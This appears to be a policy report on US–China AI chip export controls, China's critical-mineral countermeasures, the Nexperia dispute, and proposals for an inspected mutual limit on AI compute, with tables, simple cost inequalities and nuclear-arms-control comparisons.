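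Gulf governments would have particular reason to object, since they have obtained American chips without such a condition. The July 2026 rule for the UAE sets conditions on who receives and uses the chips, not on whether developers train models safely. A certified regime would add a second set of requirements and give foreign inspectors a say over national AI projects. The bargaining might resemble the region's nuclear negotiations. In 2009 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation, but it secured the right to seek better terms if a neighbour got them. Saudi Arabia refused for years to make the same promise. One generous exception to a chip agreement could lead other governments to demand one too.

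The United States would also have to meet the standard. It imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so the agreement's import ban would formally apply to it, and few other importers would accept an inspection regime that exempted the country with the most compute. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report the largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the agency would probably want new federal rules before certifying the country.

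China's participation would matter more each year. In 2026 a state that lost access to American chips could not replace many of them with Huawei's. Once China has chips to export, it could sell them to any country that failed certification, and the agreement would then have little force unless China joined.

Even so, Belfield's proposal addresses the weakness that importers found in all three American designs. Importers would know the standard in advance, and an agency would judge whether they had met it. That should lower q₁, the chance of a cutoff after accepting oversight, more than a promise from Washington alone would. For this to work, supplier states would have to give up the right to refuse certified buyers for other reasons, a right American officials have kept in every rule they have written so far.

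## Critical minerals as a counterweight to chip controls

Unlike most countries that accept American conditions on chips, China has a lot to withhold in return. Its companies refine most of the world's gallium, rare earths and several other materials used in electronics. Since 2023, China has responded to controls on chips and chipmaking tools by restricting exports of these materials.

### Cheap inputs that are hard to replace

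Akimitsu measures minerals on the same concentration index as chips, where a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Stage | China's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth mining | 69% | 5,054 |
| Rare-earth reserves | 52% | 3,394 |

China's position in rare earths and gallium depends more on its refineries than on its mineral deposits. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. Their ore is more widespread than the plants that refine it. Brazil, for example, holds a quarter of the world's reserves but produces almost no rare earths. Gallium has no ore of its own. Alumina refineries recover traces of it from bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

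An AI processor is mostly silicon. Gallium goes mainly into other components, such as power converters, military radar and the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Rare-earth magnets go into motors for cars, weapons and chipmaking tools. Cutting off supplies of these minerals would probably halt some car factories before it halted a chip factory.

Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies in losing the supply of these metals rather than in paying more for them. A higher price would do little damage because the metals account for so little of the cost of the products that contain them. If gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a power chip, for example, tripling its price adds only 0.2 per cent to the cost of the chip. But if the chipmaker cannot get any gallium, it cannot make the chip at all.

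China also loses little money by withholding gallium. The world produced about 909 tonnes in 2025, which would be worth $0.9 billion at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram. Nvidia earned more than twice that from H200 sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. China's lost profit π in the supplier's inequality is close to zero for gallium, so even a modest political gain can justify a ban.

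### The exchange of controls

China announced its licence requirement for gallium and germanium exports in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rule on DUV machines. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced new chip controls, China's commerce ministry said it would in principle refuse all licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also said it would block exports of any dual-use goods to American military users.

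In the notice, Beijing threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers. It was claiming authority over trade between foreigners, as Washington does under the foreign direct product rule. Beijing also had the same trouble with diversion as Washington. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico soon jumped, presumably because traders were rerouting Chinese metal.

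In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The United States started the next round on 30 September with the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would fall under the rule. The rule made it harder for a listed company to trade through an unlisted subsidiary, and it covered industries far beyond chips.

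On 9 October China announced rare-earth export rules that resembled American export controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, which includes all advanced AI chips. The gallium ban had targeted American buyers, but these rules could have given Beijing a say over TSMC's and ASML's business with any customer. In response, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

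Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, and in exchange China would suspend its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce, in *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports. The table shows where the measures stood at the start of December 2026.

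| Measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth rules of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | China | Not suspended |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | Not suspended |

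In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out that exporters still need a licence to ship gallium under the truce. Chinese officials can therefore slow supplies without announcing a new control. American officials have repeatedly complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving late and in smaller volumes than expected. 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) repeats a claim that China's rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. It attributes the figure to an unnamed think tank, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

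### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that switch and regulate current in cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018, and the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the Affiliates Rule would have applied to Nexperia too.

In late September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia. He feared that Europe would lose critical knowledge and production, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put the company's shares under an administrator.

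The Dutch government had secured the headquarters and the European fabs, but Nexperia finished most of its chips in China. About 70 per cent of shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, a manager of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global for *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 4 October Beijing stopped exports of the finished chips. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The chips are a tiny part of a car's cost, but losing them stopped production, which is the same kind of damage that a mineral cutoff would cause.

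Beijing relaxed the export ban after the Busan truce, and the Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia in November, but the company stayed divided. The Chinese unit declared itself independent, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers. In March 2026 China's commerce ministry warned that the dispute could cause another global chip shortage (Reuters, *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026)).

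Each side then began replacing the other. By September 2026 the Chinese unit had restarted Dongguan and was rebuilding its supply chain in China. According to claims from the Chinese side in Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, the Dutch side had planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and aimed to move 90 per cent of its sourcing out of China by mid-2026. In November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Court-appointed officials were also looking for investors (Evertiq (2026), *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

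The Dutch government controlled Nexperia but could not secure its output, because another government controlled a later production step. American or European fabs that send chips abroad for packaging have the same weakness. The dispute shows how quickly two sides can start to separate their supply chains once each has stopped supplying the other. Nexperia's chips are old and simple, so a year was enough to find many substitutes, but separating the supply chains for AI chips would take much longer.

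### Restraint or delay?

China's mineral controls add a cost that the supplier's inequality left out. With R as the expected loss from retaliation, a state gains from restricting exports if

v(1 − r) + P > π + R

Suppose a chip control is worth 50 to the United States and costs its companies 30 in profit, and a Chinese mineral ban in response would cost another 40. If Washington thinks the chance of a ban is 80 per cent, the expected cost of retaliation, R, is 32. The total expected cost is then 62, so the control is not worthwhile. If new mines and refineries outside China reduced the damage from a ban to 10, R would fall to 8 and the total to 38, and the control would be worthwhile.

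Some analysts expect mutual vulnerability to restrain new controls, which requires R to stay high on both sides. Others expect it only to delay them until each side has built its own supply and R has fallen. The two predictions are the same for the early years, before either side has finished building.

The first year of the truce fits both. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing. The Affiliates Rule, which would have affected thousands of companies, stayed suspended, but American officials had not withdrawn it.

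On 16 November 2026 the United States broke with this pattern by releasing its rule on remote access and chip shipments, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Neither prediction explains the timing. The United States had not waited until it was safe from retaliation, since it still depended on Chinese refining. The Megaspeed inquiry and the Nvidia controversy had made action against chip diversion more urgent in Washington, which raises v. American officials may also have expected a mild response. They described the rule as closing loopholes, which gave Beijing a way to avoid treating it as a breach of the truce. If the chance of a ban in the example above were 40 per cent, R would be only 16 and the control would be worth imposing.

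China's commerce ministry rejected that description. It said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings and that "if the US persists, China will take countermeasures", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban by two months. The ban would otherwise have resumed when the suspension lapsed on 27 November.

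The extension is good evidence that China held back that month because it was vulnerable. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that renewed rare-earth controls would destroy the truce and that Beijing needed to stop American restrictions from escalating, NDTV reported. Beijing also had reason to save its strongest response, because Congress had not yet passed the chip bills and Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. A two-month extension lets China reconsider soon after both governments decide whether to renew the truce.

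So far, the fear of retaliation has held back the broadest measures, such as the Affiliates Rule and China's 0.1 per cent threshold, but not a narrower rule aimed at AI chips. Thirteen months is too short to show whether this restraint will last. Both governments are preparing to depend less on each other. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China's priority is to wean itself off the United States "within the next two to three years". Trump said on 17 November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

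A better test will come when large new refineries open outside China. If Washington then revives the Affiliates Rule or something similar, the truce will look more like a delay. If it still holds back, something else must be restraining it, such as the risk of losing Chinese customers.

### Refineries, fabs and the time to replace them

The time each side needs to replace the other's supplies varies greatly by product.

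| What the buyer lacks | Example of a replacement | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Recovery equipment at an existing alumina refinery | One to two years on developers' schedules |
| Rare-earth magnets | MP Materials' second American magnet plant, announced in July 2025 | Three years, if it opens in 2028 as planned |
| Rare-earth ore | A new mine at a known deposit | Four to five years for construction alone |
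| Advanced chips, with foreign tools available | TSMC's first Arizona fab, announced in May 2020 | Four and a half years to volume production |
| EUV machines | China's project in Shenzhen | Three to five years from prototype to working chips, on its own targets |

Gallium supplies are the easiest to replace. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. In October 2025 the United States agreed to invest in a plant in Western Australia that would produce 100 tonnes a year, about 11 per cent of world output.

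Rare earths will take longer. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but are only about a tenth as strong as rare-earth magnets, and companies collect less than 5 per cent of old rare-earth magnets for recycling. Trump's forecast of ten months looks too optimistic for magnets, even if it proves right for gallium, because MP Materials does not plan to open its second magnet plant until after that period ends.

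A fab takes only a little longer to build than some of these projects if its owner can buy the best tools. TSMC could buy them for Arizona, but a Chinese company under export controls cannot. China therefore has to develop its own toolmakers as well as build fabs, and it would still be years from large-scale production when it made its first working EUV chips. American manufacturers can probably end much of their dependence on Chinese minerals before Chinese chipmakers end their dependence on foreign lithography.

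China's mineral leverage will be strongest over the next few years, which gives Beijing a reason to use it in negotiations soon and Washington a reason to wait. The growth of China's chip industry has the opposite effect. It will weaken American leverage over time, so Washington has a reason to act soon and Beijing has a reason to wait. Which effect is stronger depends on whether new refineries can survive Chinese competition. Akimitsu argues that private companies will not build a refinery if a dominant competitor can sell below cost until they fail. Governments can reduce that risk by guaranteeing a price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials a price for ten years and became its largest shareholder.

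A mineral ban makes refining projects outside China more attractive because it raises prices there and frightens buyers into signing long contracts. This appears to have happened already with gallium, as refining projects have been announced in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States since the 2023 controls. Cheap and steady exports would discourage investment in these competitors, so China may keep its leverage longest if it rarely restricts exports.

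## What a US–China limit on compute would ask of both chip industries

The trade truce holds back some export restrictions, but it leaves the United States and China free to build as much computing power as they can. Under a mutual limit, each would restrict its own compute and let the other check that it was complying. The fullest plan for such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett. They propose to stop every country from building AI much smarter than humans, which they think could cause human extinction.

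They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the draft. It is still relevant to people who are less worried about AI. Barnett argues in his own paper that a government that wanted only to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same monitoring.

### Ceilings, registers and inspectors

Under the draft, governments would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre, who could examine the code and the training data. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so companies could not train successors to their existing models in the usual way, though they could keep running the existing ones.

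Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit the ceiling, since that many would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

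Inspectors would stay at the declared sites, with cameras and equipment to measure power use and network traffic. If they could not tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

A council would oversee all this. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and each would have a veto. The vetoes would weaken the rules for suspected secret sites. Either government could request a "challenge inspection", but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so a government could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was at the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

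### What fabs and toolmakers would have to accept

| Part of the draft | Fabs, memory makers and packaging plants | Toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | Lose orders for new training clusters | Lose some orders for new fabs |
| Declared data centres | Ship AI chips only to known destinations | No direct duty |
| Tracked production | Admit monitors at every step, or stop making AI chips | Obtain American and Chinese consent for each sale |
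| Limits on output | Make little more than replacements, if both governments agree | Sell fewer machines for expansion |
| Limits on research | Stop improving how they make AI chips | Stop developing better machines for AI chips |

The rule on tools would apply to sales within a country as well as exports. As written, China could stop ASML from supplying TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and the United States could stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying SMIC. The Netherlands and Japan would have no vote unless the two founding members let them join the council. Scher and colleagues treat tools more strictly than chips because a chip lasts a few years, while a fab can keep making chips for much longer. They worry that a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

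Finished chips would move more freely between members than they do now. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, so Nvidia could sell its best products to declared data centres in China. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. Even ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or better processes would need authorisation, so SMIC would need permission to sell them to a carmaker in a non-member country.

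The limits on research might harm the industry most. Members would stop designing more efficient AI chips and improving the processes used to make them, partly because a data centre with efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Many of the same production lines make phone processors, so the ban could slow progress on those too. It would also keep China's chipmakers well behind TSMC and end the Shenzhen project to build an EUV machine. China would get access to Nvidia's chips and give up trying to do without them, which is nearly the opposite of its policy since 2014.

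The council could cap annual production so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave. If the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count each last five years, replacing them would take about 4 million a year, but UBS expects Chinese suppliers alone to ship 5.5 million in 2028. The comparison is rough because these chips vary greatly in power. Still, some fabs would have to make fewer AI chips than they had planned, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which ones before there could be a cap.

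TSMC's role makes Taiwan's consent necessary. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taipei would find chip inspections harder to accept than nuclear ones because, under the draft, Washington and Beijing would receive everything the inspectors learn. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would therefore get details of the island's most valuable factories.

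Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes that every country with advanced chipmaking, not only the US and China, help negotiate the agreement. A new agency would then collect reports on computing use. These countries would have more reason to accept rules they had helped write. But each country that later built an advanced fab would also join the negotiations, making agreement harder to reach.

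### When joining pays

A state gains from joining a mutual limit if

hG > C

Here h is the state's confidence, from 0 to 1, that its rival will comply, and G is what the rival's restraint is worth to the state. C is what the state gives up, including the AI it does not build, the chip sales its companies lose and the secrets inspectors learn. If G is 100 and C is 40, the state should join when h is above 0.4.

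A rival's chip industry affects both h and G. The table shows a hypothetical American view of China at three stages and holds C at 40.

| China's chip industry | h | G | hG | Should the United States join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on foreign chips and tools | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | No |
| Makes most of its chips but needs some foreign tools | 0.7 | 70 | 49 | Yes |
| Needs no foreign suppliers | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | No |

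G is low while a chip shortage already restrains China, and it rises as China becomes able to build what it wants. But h falls, because chips made and used in China leave no foreign sales or customs records. In the last row of this example, joining would become worthwhile again if better inspection raised h from 0.3 to 0.5.

Beijing has to make the same calculation about the United States. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so the same percentage error in counting them would hide many more chips. Beijing may be as worried about American politics as about miscounting, because successive administrations have rewritten chip rules and a president could withdraw from an agreement.

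The inequality makes joining look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that a state whose rival cheats loses only C. The cheater might also gain a decisive lead, so a cautious government would want h to be well above the threshold.

### Fifty thousand missing chips

Suppose a country makes a million AI chips a year and inspectors miss 5 per cent of them, or 50,000 chips. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so the missing ones could be enough for a secret project. They would easily exceed the draft's ceiling. If 50,000 H100s worked as efficiently as the 16 in Scher and colleagues' example, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours.

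A fab could hide chips by underreporting its yield. Suppose it prints 2 million dies and reports that half of them work. If 52.5 per cent actually work, it has 1.05 million good dies and can hide 50,000. Inspectors who knew only how many wafers went in would miss this, so they would also have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed.

Inspectors could compare records from different factories. If each processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 50,000 hidden processors need 400,000 hidden stacks. A cheating government would have to falsify the records of memory and packaging plants too. This check works best if some of those plants are in other countries, so self-sufficiency in chips would weaken it.

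Counting also has to become more accurate as output grows. To limit missing chips to 10,000 a year, inspectors could tolerate the following errors.

| AI chips made in a year | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 5 million, JPMorgan's forecast for China in 2028 | 0.2% |

Better algorithms make a given number of missing chips more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 5,600 in two years. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a few chips are enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before training starts.

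For the same reasons, Barnett argues that the spread of chip production could make restraint impossible. Every new producing country adds another chip count with its own errors, and some states might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Barnett cannot say how much spread would be too much, and he doubts that anyone can. He concludes that governments should act early, but this uncertainty also makes it hard for them to judge how much to give up to keep production from spreading too far.

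Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about existing chips than new ones. They think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, and that such a fab would in any case be easier to find than a hidden data centre. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. But their confidence about new chips depends on the supply chain still having only a few producers, which national chip policies are meant to change.

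### Ways to check, and what they expose

Governments could raise h by combining several kinds of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options and finds that most need years of research. It also argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The table draws on this review and later work by Scher and colleagues.

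| Method | Readiness | What the inspected side reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chip production | Could start now, but need independent checks | Output, yields and customers |
| Inspectors and cameras in fabs | Could start with consent, once governments agree on procedures | Manufacturing methods and new designs |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Could start with consent | Location and size, including at military sites |
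| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Little, since inspectors need no access to code |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, training data and perhaps models |
| Security hardware built into chips | Needs years of development | Depends on the design |
| Satellites, power records, interviews and informants | In use now, but weak against small sites | Whatever its rival's intelligence services find |

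Slow connections can hinder training without blocking ordinary use because chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge volumes of data, while a chip that answers users' questions mostly sends out words. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions but could not easily join thousands of other chips in a training run. However, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, and each advance weakens this check.

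Inspectors could get more detailed evidence by repeating declared work. A data centre would log everything its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check that the results matched. If the log accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a large secret run. It would be hard to find a computer on which an American company would let Chinese officials run its code, or a Chinese company would let American officials run its own.

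Hardware that both sides could trust, such as the sealed guarantee processor described earlier, would reduce the need for inspectors. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for retrofitting in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms in chips and expected good ones to take another two to five years.

Fabs are harder to inspect than data centres because watching the exits isn't enough. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors spent 13 years outside former missile factories, where they could weigh the vehicles that came out and x-ray some of them. A missile needs a large vehicle, but a worker could carry several AI processors out in a coat pocket. Inspectors at a fab would have to follow wafers through the building, where they could also learn how the company makes its chips.

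One compromise would be to inspect mainly the packaging plants, where processors and memory are joined and each finished unit could receive an identity number. This would reveal less about how a fab prints its circuits than inspecting the fab itself. But inspectors would miss any dies that went missing before packaging, so they would still need reliable counts from the fab.

The sources for these judgements share a point of view. Barnett, Scher and Thiergart have all worked at the institute that wants a halt, and Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which also focuses on threats to humanity. They are open about the technical gaps. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out commercial and legal obstacles, which might stop a chipmaker or its government before any technical problem did.

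### How supplier controls help and hurt a mutual limit

American export controls make a mutual limit easier in some ways. They slow the spread of fabs, which keeps new chips countable. They also concentrate compute in fewer countries, which, as Scher and Thiergart note, reduces the number of governments that must take part. Washington can also offer to relax a control in return for inspections.

But because of the controls, Beijing sees limits on compute as containment. Chinese officials have mainly experienced such limits as a list of products that the United States will not sell them. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American rule of 16 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials would probably see an American proposal for a shared ceiling as the same policy in a new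 form, especially if it came with a freeze on chip research while China was behind.

US export controls also make inspection riskier for China. American inspectors at SMIC would learn which foreign machines and spare parts the company could not replace, and the Commerce Department could use that information to tighten the controls. Beijing would want a credible promise that Washington would not use the information this way.

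Smuggled chips add to the problem. Epoch AI's low estimate of their total, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is almost three times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. The owners have hidden these chips from American and perhaps Chinese officials, so Beijing might be unable to make an accurate first declaration even if it wanted to. An amnesty for owners who registered smuggled chips could help, but the United States would have to accept that the smuggling had succeeded.

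Washington would also find it hard to choose what to offer. Beijing has turned away many of the H200s that Washington approved, so offering more might not win many concessions. Beijing probably wants lithography machines more, because China cannot yet make equivalents. But those machines would give China production capacity that it would keep if the agreement collapsed, which is why Scher and colleagues would put chipmaking tools under the strictest rule. Washington could instead offer spare parts and servicing for declared fabs. China would value these, and the benefit would fade gradually if it expelled the inspectors.

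### What carries over from nuclear controls

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for civil nuclear technology. The draft by Scher and colleagues also borrows from the NPT by letting only members make AI chips or buy them from other members.

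Buyers' promises were not enough to control nuclear exports. In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales.

Competition between suppliers had been weakening such conditions. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe found in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear technology spreads more easily when many suppliers compete without a cartel to restrain them, because buyers can play one against another. In 1975, for example, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, despite American objections. Gheorghe also found that great powers limit the spread best when one dominates, and worst when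 several are intense rivals.

Her argument supports the earlier point that Chinese chip exports would weaken any conditions Washington set alone. An agreement with Beijing would let the two governments set conditions together, as a cartel would, but Beijing would have to refuse customers it had spent years trying to win.

Nuclear inspectors have also faced this accounting problem. The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in measuring that output would be 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. The agency therefore supplements its bookkeeping there with cameras, seals and inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that the agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide.

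Most nuclear power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so a laboratory can tell civil material from weapons material. The same AI chip, however, can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use chips as well as how many they have.

Chips are also mass-produced. The 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, few enough for inspectors to check by sampling. One large chip company ships more than 6,000 AI processors a day. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI chips are central to the economy, so investors, customers and pension funds would all lobby against a production cap.

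START is a closer precedent than the NPT for a US–China limit, which would inspect the strongest states first. The NPT let the existing nuclear states keep their weapons and required no inspections of them. START shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but by then both sides had more weapons than they needed, whereas neither the United States nor China thinks it has too many AI chips.

AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they wear out or become outdated within several years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. A hidden stock of chips would lose value unless its owner could keep adding to it, so good monitoring of new production would gradually make up for a poor initial count. Progress in algorithms offsets this loss of value by letting old chips do more, which is another reason for the draft's limits on research.

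### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for risk-based testing and human control of AI, and it opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. In July 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The plan calls for building computing power and sharing it with developing countries, and it sets no limit on chips.

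The best-known call for restraint in the United States in 2026 was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Some AI company staff had also spoken out, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who, NDTV reported, resigned that month with a warning that AI could kill all humans.

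None of Amodei's three steps, as ANI described them, is a limit on chips. Evaluators could report on what a company trains, but they would not learn how many chips a fab makes. Their reports might raise Beijing's confidence a little if it trusted the evaluators.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments began by agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

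Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the dialogue would cover on 10 November. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to use the new channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November, thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary account. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported. Such an agreement would go further than a statement by Presidents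 Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account was broader. In the Xinhua report that Global Times carried, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

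None of these reported agreements limits chips, chipmaking tools or the amount of compute either country may have. Chips came up only as a subject of dispute. The United States had tightened its own controls three days before the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is also almost impossible to check from outside, so it gives neither side practice in verification.

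The dialogue could still help with h if it covered more topics. Barnett suggests that the two governments start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how their systems' abilities are developing. Each could check the declared locations against its own satellite images, with little risk to commercial secrets, because the largest sites are already hard to hide. Exchanging production figures would require more of both chip industries. As of 4 December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
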